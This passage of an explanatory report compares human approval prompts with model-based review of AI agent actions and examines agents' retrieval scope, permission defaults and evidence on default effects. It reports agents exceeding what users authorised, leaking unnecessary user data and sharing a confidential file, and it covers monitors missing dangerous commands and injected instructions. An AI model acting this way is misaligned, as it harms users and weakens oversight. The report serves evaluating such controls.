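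These are shares of flagged sessions only. Suppose, for illustration, that each mode had a million sessions, and that the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 automatic ones. At Anthropic's rates, 63 manual sessions and 72 automatic ones would contain serious harm, so auto mode would look slightly worse. Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and anyone who followed that advice would have put riskier work in the manual group.

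The experiment with the testers is better evidence, because people and model faced the same commands. Its main weakness is that the testers had nothing of their own to lose. A developer protecting a year's work might read more closely, though the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. It is also a little unclear who the testers were. The text of Anthropic's announcement calls them professional testers, while a chart caption that Willison reproduced calls them developers. Developers ought to be better at recognising a dangerous command.

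Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer. It wants agents to work for hours without interruption, and it reported that auto mode users on its business plans ship about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). It ran or commissioned all the tests in the announcement. Two outside firms, Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs, tested auto mode against attacks, but neither tested human reviewers on the same attacks, so their results don't show whether a person would have done worse.

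Willison accepted that making people click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. He pointed to the 11% of dangerous commands that auto mode missed, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on resisting hostile instructions hidden in material that an agent reads.

### Harder cases, and a different kind of reviewer

The 89% figure comes from clearly dangerous commands. In March, Anthropic had tested its reviewing model on 52 real agent actions that went beyond what an employee wanted, and the model missed 17% of them. In most of these misses, it identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. Anthropic wrote at the time that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.

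An independent test by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found much worse results than Anthropic's. They wrote 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but left open how far the agent could go. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. It didn't review some types of action, but even among the excessive actions it did review, it missed 70.3%. It also wrongly blocked 31.9% of the acceptable actions. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to their deliberately ambiguous tasks. The test dates from April, before some of Anthropic's improvements, and did not compare auto mode with human reviewers.

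Yan's experiment did measure people and, like Anthropic's, showed that a prompt lets through a good deal that the person never asked for. But Yan's participants stopped 59.6% of overreach when asked about everything, while Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands.

The two groups had different jobs. Yan told participants that their task was to make decisions, as if supervising a new assistant, and more than a third of the actions they saw were overreach. Anthropic's testers thought they were in a coding study, saw one bad command among many ordinary ones, and had to read commands rather than plain sentences. Real work with an agent is probably closer to Anthropic's setup in how rarely bad actions occur, but a support agent's prompts are closer to Yan's in readability.

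Yan's results also cast some doubt on the idea that people are stricter when they see fewer prompts. One group saw only the actions a model passed on to them, which meant ten prompts instead of 18, yet it blocked slightly less overreach. A day of 18 actions may be too short for fatigue to matter much.

In both studies the model flagged most of what people let through. Yan's model flagged all seven cases of overreach, and blocking them instead of asking would have stopped them all. But it also flagged three actions that the tasks required, so blocking everything it flagged would have stopped the assistant from booking an airport ride that the user had asked for.

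### What a prompt costs and what it saves

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, two of them harmful at a cost of $500 each, and answering a prompt costs $0.10. At the wage in the earlier email example, $0.10 pays for 12 seconds of work. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per prompt when asked about every action.

Acting first does 1,000 of harm, because both harmful actions go through. If the agent asks about everything, the prompts count as 100. If people catch 13.6% of harmful actions, the rest do 864 of harm on average, for a total of 964. A perfect reviewer would bring the total down to 100. If a model reviews the actions instead and catches 89% of the harmful ones, 110 of harm remains on average, plus the delay from harmless actions it wrongly blocks. In Anthropic's March test on ordinary employee traffic, the model wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions, which would be about four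 here. If each delay counts as 1, the total is 114.

At these prices, asking a typical tester is barely better than not asking. Asking breaks even at a catch rate of 10%. At the 5% rate that Anthropic measured late in long sessions, asking costs 1,050, which is more than having no prompts. At the 59.6% rate of Yan's first group, it costs 504.

The size of the harm changes the ranking too:

| Policy | Harm of 50 each | Harm of 500 each | Harm of 50,000 each |
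|---|---|---|---|
| Act first | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Ask, 13.6% caught | 186 | 964 | 86,500 |
| Ask, 59.6% caught | 140 | 504 | 40,500 |
| Ask, everything caught | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Model review, 89% caught, four harmless actions blocked | 15 | 114 | 11,004 |

When mistakes do little harm, even perfect human review is only as good as acting first. When they do very great harm, the burden of prompts hardly matters, and a person only has to catch slightly more than the model's 89% to be the better choice. At a harm of 500, a person would have to catch almost 99%, because the burden of the prompts offsets most of the gain.

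Model review can also rank last. At the error rates Ji and colleagues found for reviewed actions, the two harmful actions would add 703 to the total on average, and about 318 blocked harmless actions would add 1 each. The total of 1,021 is slightly worse than acting first. Comparing it with the 964 for human review would be unfair, because nobody has measured how people do on those ambiguous tasks.

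Combining the two kinds of reviewer could let more harmful actions through than using the model alone. Suppose the model flags 89% of the harmful actions and a person can overrule it. If people refuse only 53.9% of what reaches them, as in Yan's second group, about one of the two harmful actions still goes through, and the total rises from 114 to roughly 520. The person also restores some wrongly blocked work, but that is worth at most 4 here. This calculation combines figures from two quite different experiments, so it is only a rough warning about asking people to confirm what a model has already flagged.

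These calculations all assume that a person catches the same share of bad actions however many prompts they see. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who tires. In one version, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions, and then the chance of catching a bad one falls by two percentage points with each further action until it reaches 20%. When this reviewer checked all 125 actions in a mostly difficult set, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer checked only the riskiest 64% of actions, that figure fell to 42%, because the reviewer was less tired when checking them. Turan assumed how the catch rate declines instead of measuring it in people, so the result shows how adding prompts can reduce protection, but not how many prompts it would take for a real team.

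A company can estimate how often its own reviewers catch errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and planting errors to see whether anyone catches them. The coffee company could switch off sending, slip in a draft that promises a refund it doesn't give, and see whether the evening colleague approves it. One such draft would reveal little, but about twenty, spread over several months, should be enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches one in seven from one who catches half.

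## Broad or narrow retrieval: what an agent may read

Approval prompts do little to limit what an agent reads, because most products let it search and open files without asking. Any limit on reading therefore has to be in place before the agent runs. Several settings together determine this limit, called the agent's retrieval scope.

The maker chooses which sources to connect, such as the coffee company's support mailbox and shared drive. Within those sources, the account the agent signs in with determines which files it can open. A web search setting adds the public internet, and memory adds whatever the agent has kept from earlier conversations. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that books a flight with a name and date of birth from its memory, asking the user only for a credit card. Letting more people use the agent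 gives more people access to that data through it, though it doesn't change what the agent can read.

### How a question becomes a search

Suppose the evening colleague asks the support agent whether the company replaces a cracked tank after the warranty has ended. The model writes a search query, perhaps "cracked tank replacement out of warranty". The software compares the query with an index, which it made earlier by cutting the files into short passages. A keyword search looks for passages containing the same words. An embedding search turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and picks the closest matches, so it can also find a passage that says "broken reservoir". The software leaves out anything the account in use isn't allowed to open and gives the best few passages to the model, which writes an answer or searches again.

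Copilot Studio uses the user's own account to check access to files in SharePoint (Microsoft's document storage service), Microsoft's business database and data from enterprise connectors. It does not check access to documents that the maker uploads to the agent. Microsoft also warns that in Agent Builder, its simpler tool inside Microsoft 365 Copilot, anyone who can use an agent can get at the information in its uploaded files.

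Where the check does apply, it is only as strict as the permissions behind it. On an event page posted by Sarah_Gilbert (2025), a Microsoft employee explained that Copilot can return a file shared with everyone in the organisation to any employee who searches, but shows a file shared by link only to people who have already opened the link. The owner of both files might well think of them as equally public.

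A web search works much the same way, except that the query leaves the company. In Microsoft's example, a question about trends in electric vehicle sales becomes "latest global electric vehicle sales statistics 2025", so Bing receives a few keywords instead of the conversation. Microsoft removes the customer's identity from the query, but a name the user typed could still be among the keywords. According to the same documentation, Bing uses logged queries to improve its service. But *Copilot Studio product terms update for Bing query data* says the February 2026 terms rule out that use, along with advertising and AI training, for people who sign in with a work account.

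### Whose account the agent uses

An agent that signs in to the shared drive as the head of support can show a colleague on the evening shift files that only she may open. The drive checks her permissions instead of his because the request comes from her account, so this can happen even when every access check works as designed.

By default, Copilot Studio lets makers choose whether an agent uses their own credentials or those of each user. Microsoft warns that using the maker's credentials may expose data that only the maker is permitted to see. Administrators can block maker credentials with a control that became generally available on 25 August 2026 and is off by default, according to itelio, a site that reposts Microsoft's notices. Once maker credentials are blocked, every tool in the affected environment immediately requires the user to sign in, and agents that run on a schedule fail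 because no user is there to sign in.

OpenAI offers makers the same choice, and lets administrators control by role, through a separate permission, who can publish agents that carry their own connections. A maker who uses a shared account can restrict the agent with action constraints, but these limit what the agent may request, not what the app returns. In OpenAI's example, a maker blocks email searches for the word "confidential", but a different search can still return a confidential email. A constraint that lets the agent read only one named document should work better, because the request identifies what the app will return.

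Using a service account, as OpenAI advises, avoids lending out a person's access, but everyone who runs the agent still gets the same access. The Google Cloud forum thread *BigQuery table in Gemini Enterprise is fully accessible despite no access permissions* describes a user who couldn't open a table in Google's data warehouse but could read all of it through the Gemini Enterprise agent app. A reply explained that the app reaches the warehouse through its own service account. Such an account protects data only if somebody has given it few permissions.

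In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Share an agent* warned that sharing an agent built with Agent Designer also shared access to all the agent's data sources. By October, Google Cloud's *Share a chat agent*, which covers agents built with Workflow Builder, limited that warning to uploaded files and said that connectors respect each user's permissions. It is unclear whether Google changed the software or only the description, so a company with older agents would be wise to test them with an account that has little access.

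### Defaults that widen the scope

A new agent in Agent Builder is private, with "Only you" selected. But Microsoft by default lets every maker share agents with the whole organisation, though administrators have been able to restrict this since October 2025, according to itelio's *Org-Wide Sharing Control for Agents Built in Copilot Studio lite*. Google also lets makers share agents with any colleague without an administrator's approval. Makers who share an Agent Builder agent with named people can also give them access to its SharePoint files. Those people keep that access even if the maker later removes them from the agent.

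Web search can also be on by default. In *I tried answer based on files in Knowledge*, Kema (2026) uploaded a file of invented company figures to a new Copilot Studio agent and asked for one company's profit margin. The agent answered correctly from the file, but real companies' financial documents had appeared among the candidate sources. Kema had not turned web search on, and after Kema turned it off, the agent consulted only the file.

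An agent may also draw on general knowledge, meaning what the model learned in training, which makers may not think of as a source. Copilot Studio has a switch for it, and Microsoft's training exercise *Generative Answers* begins by having learners turn it off. Agent Builder has a narrower control, "Only use specified sources", which is off by default according to CloudScout's *New declarative agent control to prioritize agent knowledge sources*. Even when this control is on, the agent uses general knowledge for simple requests such as translating a phrase.

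In 2026 Microsoft moved two more defaults towards broad access. Topedia's *Microsoft enables Copilot in SharePoint by default on all SharePoint sites* (2026) reported that the company would switch Copilot in SharePoint from no sites to all sites in mid-June. It advised administrators who had never changed the setting to select "no sites" explicitly. Since late August, new agents in Agent Builder have started with their capabilities turned on and with access similar to Microsoft 365 Copilot's, according to itelio's *Agent Builder capabilities update*. Makers can still narrow that access, and the change did not affect existing agents. As of April, a maker could limit an agent to particular Teams chats, but adding email meant including the whole mailbox of whoever was using the agent.

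A much older default underlies all of these. SharePoint's sharing settings start at the most permissive option, as Microsoft tells administrators preparing for Copilot and agents. An agent searching a SharePoint site inherits the site's permissions, so loose access to the site produces overly broad answers, according to Microsoft's *Configure SharePoint Site Access and Sharing Controls for Agents*. A maker can therefore leave every agent setting alone and still get a very broad scope, because of a sharing default that nobody at the maker's company chose.

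| Setting | Starting value | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI workspace agents, Enterprise plan | Off at launch | Administrator |
| Copilot Studio: maker's credentials | Allowed | Administrator |
| Copilot Studio: web search | On, in Kema's test | Maker or administrator |
| Agent Builder: access to a new agent | Maker only | Maker |
| Agent Builder: right to share with the whole organisation | Every maker | Administrator |
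| Agent Builder: "Only use specified sources" | Off | Maker |
| Gemini Enterprise: sharing without approval | Allowed | Administrator |
| SharePoint: file sharing | Most permissive option | Administrator |

### Information that is permitted but out of place

Access rights record who may open a file, but not why the file exists or what its author expected to happen to it. Contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, takes both into account. It holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting it came from. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) lists the five things that describe a flow: its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information, and the terms on which the sender passes it to the recipient.

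The former customer sent her angry letter to the support team to settle the dispute over her refund. If a manager rereads it to decide her case, that use fits the terms on which she shared it. If the agent quotes it to the customer with the cracked tank, both the recipient and the purpose have changed. The evening colleague may have been allowed to open the letter, in which case an access check would not have stopped the agent from using it.

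An agent may be unable to see such norms. In one test case from *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to share everything in an onboarding folder with a colleague. One of the three files has a harmless title but contains pay guidance that the personnel department had put there temporarily. The model shared all three. In a second case, an agent reads a document meant for partners and then a confidential quarterly report, and the user asks for a combined summary to send to a partner. Reading each document looks safe by itself, but the summary would give the partner confidential figures.

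Data minimisation is the related principle that an organisation should collect, use and share only the personal information it needs. It can conflict with contextual integrity. The angry letter might help the agent work out how the company handles late refunds, so a loose reading of "needs" would allow the agent to use it, but contextual integrity would still be a reason not to quote it. Kochar and colleagues note that companies tend to define their purposes broadly, for instance as "improving services", and propose tying minimisation to the task the user has authorised.

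That is harder for an agent than for a web form with fixed fields. Kochar and colleagues identify three difficulties: working out what data a request in ordinary language requires, keeping irrelevant data out of the model's reasoning, and limiting permissions before anyone knows which ones the task will need. Wu, Yang and colleagues explain that developers tend to give agents unrestrained access because a model can't use a tool or a piece of data without information that it exists. Asking users to decide instead may not help much, since participants in the same researchers' study of 205 people commonly gave an imagined assistant too much access or too little.

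Agents also tend to disclose the data they hold. *SPILLage* (2026) tested shopping agents on Amazon and eBay and found that in every configuration they revealed more about their users than the task required. With GPT-4o on Amazon, one agent framework openly revealed unnecessary information 182 times in the text it entered and 905 times through its behaviour on the site. A reviewer who checked only the text would have missed most of these disclosures. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and newer ones may reveal less.

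### How much is within reach

Most figures on exposure come from companies that sell data protection. According to Concentric AI's *Data Risk Report 2H 2025* (2025), Microsoft's Copilot accessed an average of almost three million sensitive records per customer in the first half of 2025, over an average of just over 3,000 user interactions. That is nearly 1,000 records per interaction, so the count probably includes records that a search touched but nobody saw. TechRadar reported that Concentric AI also found privileged information in 57% of the data its customers shared organisation-wide. Varonis, another vendor, found sensitive files exposed to all employees through Copilot at 90% of the organisations it studied, according to CPABC's *Proactive Steps Needed to Mitigate AI’s Impact on Data Security*.

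These numbers measure what people could have seen. A survey of more than 850 IT and security leaders comes closer to measuring what went wrong. *ShareGate survey says AI exposed data at 29% of firms* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 93% of respondents were confident in their controls, but only 51% had reviewed the whole organisation after turning on Microsoft's AI tools. ShareGate also sells software for managing Microsoft 365. These sources show that overly wide permissions are common, but none compares broad agents with narrow ones, so they don't show how much harm a narrower default would prevent.

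### What wider retrieval does to answers

Giving an agent more files can make its answers worse, even when nobody objects to its reading them. In *When More Documents Hurt RAG*, Subedi, Abdelaty and Sheshappanavar (2026) studied a chatbot at Wyoming's transport department. They used 32 questions and kept the documents containing the answers in the index while adding others. The share of the ten retrieved passages that came from the right documents fell from about 76% with 54 documents in the index to 28% with 1,128. Recall, the share of the right documents that the search found, fell from 97.5% to 75%. Small categories were affected most. For questions about the design manual, for example, over half of the results came from elsewhere.

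Agents that can search repeatedly can also lose accuracy when they have more documents to search. When *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) enlarged a test collection from 100,000 documents to a million, one agent's accuracy fell from 77% to 69%, and the best agent's fell from 84% to 79%. In *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), adding millions of web documents lowered one model's accuracy with embedding search from 10.36% to 7.11%, although keyword search got better at finding the right documents.

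Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Less LLM, More Documents*, found the opposite. They had models answer general-knowledge questions using a collection of web documents that grew from about 22 million to 264 million. On one test, a mid-sized model's share of exactly correct answers rose from 28.5% to 34.9%, with most of the gain coming from the first few increases in collection size. The larger collection was more likely to contain a passage with the answer.

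The experiments are compatible because in Wyoming the answers were already in the index, so extra documents could only interfere, while in Ning and colleagues' test the extra documents often supplied the answer. So widening an agent's scope should help when the narrow collection lacks answers and hurt when it already has them. Ning and colleagues caution against applying their results to company data, which a model is unlikely to have seen in training.

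In Wyoming's results, restricting each search to a category raised the share of relevant passages from 77% to about 85% but didn't significantly improve the answers. Models can evidently ignore some irrelevant material. But these experiments mostly added unrelated documents, and an outdated version of the right document is probably harder to ignore because it looks just like an answer. Microsoft advises administrators to archive inactive sites partly so that agents refer to current content.

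### A staff-policy agent, in numbers

Suppose a company builds an agent that answers employees' questions about topics such as leave and expenses. It can search either a folder of 200 policy files or the whole company drive of 50,000 files. Employees ask 1,000 questions a month. The folder contains the answers to 900 of them, and the drive contains the answers to 980, because some rules exist only in local memos.

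Subedi and colleagues' search found about 93% of the right documents when it had 200 to search. If the policy agent does as well, it finds 837 answers in the folder. The same search found 75% at 1,128 documents, so 75% is a generous guess for the whole drive, which holds more. A better search might find 90%. Suppose also that when the agent can read the whole drive, two answers a month reveal something private from a file that someone shared too widely.

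| Scope and search quality | Answers in scope | Found | Missed | Private disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 policy files, 93% found | 900 | 837 | 163 | 0 |
| 50,000 files, 75% found | 980 | 735 | 265 | 2 |
| 50,000 files, 90% found | 980 | 882 | 118 | 2 |

With the weaker search, searching the whole drive is worse on both counts. With the better one, it finds 45 more answers but leads to two disclosures. If a disclosure does $2,000 of harm, the broad scope is worthwhile only if a missed answer costs more than about $89 on average (4,000 divided by 45). Most missed answers take an employee a few minutes and an email to the personnel department to resolve. But if one in 100 leads someone to miss a deadline worth $10,000, those missed deadlines alone bring the average to $100.

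The result also depends on how complete the folder is. If the folder contains fewer than about 790 of the 1,000, searching it finds fewer answers than even the weaker search of the drive.

### When the missing document does the harm

The case for a narrow default is that an agent can't reveal what it can't read, and a maker who needs it to read more can expand its access. This works for the parking policy, but it works badly when nobody notices that something is missing.

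Suppose the coffee company's engineers have written a notice warning that tanks from one batch can crack and leak onto the heating element. The notice is in the engineering folder, and the support agent can read only the support folder. The agent offers the customer a new tank and tells her she can keep using the machine until it arrives. The agent has exposed no private data, but the customer may get an electric shock. She can't widen the agent's scope. The head of support could, but has no reason to think of it.

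People who set limits in advance do overlook real needs. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) derived a maximum set of permissions for each department from a company policy, then had a model write plausible work requests without seeing those limits. In 46 cases the request needed a permission that the department lacked, and the paper concluded that most of the limits at fault were too tight. Because the requests were synthetic, the number is weak evidence of how often this happens in a real company.

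Subedi and colleagues measured the accuracy lost by searching in the wrong place. On a collection that combined nine public sources, searching everything led to correct answers 78.2% of the time. When the software first picked one section and searched only there, the figure dropped to 56.4%. A softer method, which searches both the likeliest sections and the whole collection and then merges the results, reached 82.7%, although its answers kept less closely to the sources. This method doesn't protect privacy, however, because the agent can still read everything.

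When a narrow agent built in Agent Builder finds nothing in its sources, its reply depends on the "Only use specified sources" setting. If the setting is on, the agent says it can't find the information, and the employee knows to ask someone. The setting is off by default, so the model may instead fill the gap with what it learned in training about leave policies in general. The employee can then get a confident wrong answer and have less reason to check it.

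Limits can also lead makers to work around them. A maker whose colleagues can't open a SharePoint file may upload a copy to the agent, which makes its contents available to everyone who uses the agent. Someone then has to remember to replace the copy when the original changes.

The number of files an agent can read is a poor measure of how safe its scope is. The engineers' notice contains no personal data, and the former customer's letter would rarely help answer a question. Adding the folder of safety notices and removing the old correspondence would make the support agent more useful and less likely to reveal personal information, even if the total number of files went up. Microsoft's Restricted Content Discovery similarly lets administrators keep an entire risky site out of Copilot's results while the people who work there can still open its files.

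## Why people keep defaults, and how large the effect is

Stickiness is the degree to which people keep a setting because it is the default. Suppose a platform finds that 95% of its makers have left their agents on act-first. Some of them wanted that setting and would have picked it on a blank form, so they don't count towards stickiness. Others never saw the setting, put off learning about the alternatives, or assumed that the platform had chosen it because it was best.

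Researchers compare similar groups that start from different defaults, because counting how many people keep a setting doesn't show why they keep it. If 80% of people end up with an option when it is the default, and 50% do when they have to ask for it, the default has changed the result for 30 people in every hundred. A third group, given no default, shows what people pick when they have to decide.

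### A pension plan that changed its default

The best-known evidence comes from Madrian and Shea's *The Power of Suggestion* (2000), which studied the 401(k) plan at a large American health care and insurance company. A 401(k) is a workplace pension account into which employees pay part of their salary. Before 1 April 1998, employees had to sign up and choose a contribution rate and investment funds. From that date, the company enrolled new employees automatically unless they opted out. It put 3% of their pay in a money market fund, a cautious investment with low returns. The available rates and funds and the employer's own contributions stayed the same.

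Among employees with three to 15 months at the company, participation was 37% for those hired in the year before the change and 86% for those hired after it. The company had also started letting employees join sooner, but Madrian and Shea found that this made almost no difference.

Of the new employees, 61% had exactly the default rate and the default fund. Only 1% of earlier employees had that combination, so very few of the 61% would have picked it for themselves.

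The default also led some employees to save less than they otherwise would have. Madrian and Shea estimate that about 12% of the new employees were contributing 3% when they would otherwise have chosen a different rate. The average contribution among savers fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%. If non-savers count as zero, the average across all employees still rose, from about 2.7% to 3.8%. But Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011) points to a passage in the published version of the study that mentions simulations suggesting total saving could end up lower after only a few years.

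### Effort, advice and a point of reference

Researchers usually give three reasons why people keep defaults. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) calls them ease, endorsement and endowment. Ease means keeping the default takes less effort than working out what would be better and changing it. Endorsement means people take the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. Endowment means people treat the default as something they already have and judge the alternatives by what they would lose by switching.

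People tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, so the default can change how they see the same choice. A maker whose agent starts on act-first sees switching to ask-first as losing speed, while a maker whose agent starts on ask-first sees switching to act-first as giving up a safeguard.

An experiment can separate the mechanisms by changing one thing at a time. If more people keep a default when opting out takes more steps, effort matters. If fewer people keep it when they distrust whoever set it, endorsement matters. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study that found this effect of distrust. They also cite one in which simply labelling a policy "the status quo" made it more attractive, which points to endowment. Other researchers have timed people's decisions to measure ease and recorded their thoughts to look for endowment.

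Madrian and Shea could also test whether people treat a default as an endorsement. The company never automatically enrolled anyone hired before April 1998, but some of those employees signed up after it began automatically enrolling new hires. They had to choose a fund themselves, so the default saved them no effort. Even so, they were much more likely to choose the money market fund, the default for new hires, than colleagues who had joined the plan earlier. The most plausible explanation is that they took the default as the company's advice.

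The share of automatically enrolled savers who still had both the default contribution rate and the default fund fell from 92% to 57% over their first 15 months. This is also a sign of procrastination, since people putting off a complicated decision would leave the defaults gradually. Participation hardly fell after the first month, which suggests that most of these savers were willing to save, though not necessarily at that rate or in that fund.

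A default can still influence people who have changed part of it. Among automatically enrolled savers who had changed something about their plan, about 30% still kept all their money in the default money market fund, compared with about 6% of savers hired before automatic enrollment began. A maker who changes one setting may likewise leave nearby settings at their defaults.

Jachimowicz and colleagues tried to compare the mechanisms across many studies by having two trained raters judge how strongly each was at work. Defaults had larger effects where the raters saw more endorsement or endowment, but not where they saw more ease. The studies rarely varied how hard it was to leave the default, so effort may still matter. Governments do vary it. Chile once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, and later required a notarised statement.

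### Organ donors on paper

In the other famous case, on organ donation, Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people to imagine that they had just moved to a new American state, where the default was either to be a donor or not to be one. Participants could accept or change their status. According to Coglode's *We tend to accept the option pre-chosen for us*, 82% were donors when donating was the default and 42% when it was not.

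Johnson and Goldstein also compared countries, and found that rates of consent to organ donation were in the high nineties where people had to opt out and far lower where they had to opt in. Jachimowicz and colleagues think such results influenced governments, and list Argentina, Uruguay, Chile and Wales among the places that adopted opt-out systems between 2005 and 2015.

These figures measure recorded consent, though, and researchers have since disputed how much higher consent rates increase transplants. In an opt-out system, consent may mean only that someone never filled in a form. Doctors may still consult the family, and a hospital has to identify a possible donor in time and have a team ready to operate. Countries differ in these practices as well as in their defaults, so comparing them can't isolate the default's effect. The experiment does isolate that effect, but its participants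 only imagined making the choice about registering.

The same gap can occur in an agent builder. If every maker kept the ask-first default, human oversight would look complete from the settings, even if people approved nearly every request, as Claude Code's users did in 2026.

### The average of 58 comparisons

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons between opt-in and opt-out groups, with 73,675 participants. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (*d* = 0.68). For yes-or-no choices, the difference was about 27 percentage points.

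The results varied widely. Defaults had a clear positive effect in 46 comparisons, had no clear effect in ten, and made people less likely to choose the default option in two. About 98% of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Defaults had a stronger effect on purchasing decisions and seemed to have a weaker one on environmental decisions, but the study features and the raters' scores explained little of the variation. White and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, contrast these results with an earlier claim that default effects are "powerful and law-like".

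The 27 points measure the distance between two opposite defaults, so the effect of one default compared with an active choice is probably smaller. Suppose again that 30% of makers would pick act-first if the builder made them choose, and that this share lies between the results under the two defaults. If the act-first default accounted for the whole 27 points, 57% of makers would have act-first agents under that default. If each default shifted the share by the same amount, the figure would be about 44%.

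For 95% of makers to end up with the default setting, making it the default would have to raise its share by 65 percentage points. In the company Madrian and Shea studied, automatic enrolment raised participation by 49 points, and raised the share of employees with the exact default combination of contribution rate and fund by 60 points. An effect of 65 points is therefore possible, but it would be exceptional.

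### The dispute over nudges

A default is a kind of nudge, which is a change in how options are presented that steers people without forbidding any option or much changing their incentives. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects of nudges from 212 publications and found an average of *d* = 0.43. Two groups of researchers soon replied that publication bias had inflated this average, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published.

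Maier, Bartoš and colleagues combined several statistical models of publication bias, giving more weight to those that fitted the data better (*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, 2022). This adjustment reduced the estimated average effect of nudging from 0.43 to 0.04.

Maier and colleagues class defaults as "structure" nudges, along with other ways of arranging options. Their correction cut the average effect for this category from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the average was 0.23. They called the evidence for structure nudges undecided, whereas they found evidence against an average effect for nudges that only provide information. Their title is therefore too sweeping for defaults, but it is not safe to assume that defaults work as well as the uncorrected figures imply.

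The other reply, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues' *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (2022), used three corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. It names defaults as an exception, but cites the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues as support, so this isn't independent confirmation.

Jachimowicz and colleagues had already tested for publication bias. One test suggested that studies with larger effects were missing, and that adding them would raise the average effect from 0.68 to 0.80. They advise caution because such tests can mislead when results vary this much. Applying the newer corrections to studies of defaults alone would be more informative.

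The corrections have critics too. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the near-zero averages depend on assuming that true effects follow a bell curve. A bell curve centred near zero has about as many negative effects as positive ones, but 91% of the measured effects were positive. Under that assumption, the shortage of negative effects means that researchers left many negative results unpublished. It could also mean that most nudges do very little and a few do a lot.

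Replication Index estimates that the positive effects average 0.37, with a range from 0.14 to 0.60. An average of positive effects must be positive, so this doesn't show that a typical nudge works. It does support the narrower point, which Maier and colleagues accept, that some nudges may work even if the overall average is close to zero.

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objects to averaging the studies at all, because they are too different for the mean to be very informative. The same objection applies to the average effect of 0.68 for defaults, which combines choices about pensions, vaccination and electricity tariffs.

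More recent summaries haven't settled the matter. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses in which nudges had an average effect of 0.27, but this fell close to zero after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. The average was 0.40 for structure nudges and 0.23 for information nudges, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

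### Government trials left defaults out

DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided the problem of unpublished results by collecting every trial run by two large American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. Their main analysis covered 126 trials with 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised uptake by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals.

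The academic trials had a median of 484 people per nudge, compared with about 10,000 in the government trials. A small trial needs a large effect to reach statistical significance, so selective publication inflates the published effects of small trials more. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Most of the rest came from differences between the nudges, because academics more often dealt with people in person, while the government teams relied on letters and emails.

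DellaVigna and Linos excluded changes of default from both sets of trials. The nudge units had tested only two such changes, both in one trial, and institutional constraints largely prevented them from making more. The 1.4 points therefore describe the effect of reminders, simpler letters and comparisons with other people. They are a reason to distrust small published experiments on defaults, but they don't measure how inflated those experiments' results are, so they don't imply that a 27-point default effect must shrink to four or five points in practice.

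### What is left after several years

Newer pension research is a more direct challenge because it concerns defaults themselves. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine companies that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic contribution increases, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

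The estimated average gain in saving was 2.6% of income when extrapolated from employees' first year, assuming that 85% of people would accept the automatic increases. Choi and colleagues' fullest estimate, which follows people for longer and allows for job changes and withdrawals, was 0.6%. Automatic enrolment alone added 0.6% and automatic increases alone added 0.2%.

Part of the effect disappeared because employees who were not automatically enrolled raised their contributions faster than those who were. Some of the default's effect was therefore on when people saved, rather than whether they did. Many employees also refused the automatic increases. At 21 companies, only 43% accepted the first increase when it was due, and 29% accepted the third. The earlier estimate of 85% came mostly from data that ended before the first increase was due.

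The remaining losses had little to do with whether people kept the setting. Some employees left before they were entitled to all of their employer's contributions, and departing employees withdrew 42% of the money in their accounts as cash. Choi and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with Madrian and Shea's, because people can be very likely to keep a default in the first year even if it adds little to their wealth at retirement.

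It is less certain that 0.6% is typical, since nine companies are a small sample. Vanguard, a large manager of pension plans, found that about 60% of employees in its plans had accepted automatic increases. Choi and colleagues suspect that employees at the companies they studied may have noticed the dates more.

For an agent builder, the catching-up matters most. If makers would have switched from ask-first to act-first within a month anyway, an act-first default affects only that month. But during that month an agent may send a harmful email that nobody can withdraw.

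### When a default is strong

Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues argue that no intervention of this kind produces the same result everywhere, and that applying a finding to a new setting requires evidence about the mechanism behind it. The conditions below follow that advice. Experiments support the condition about time, but the one about firm preferences is still partly a hypothesis.

| Condition | The default tends to be stronger when | The default tends to be weaker when | Main evidence |
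|---|---|---|---|
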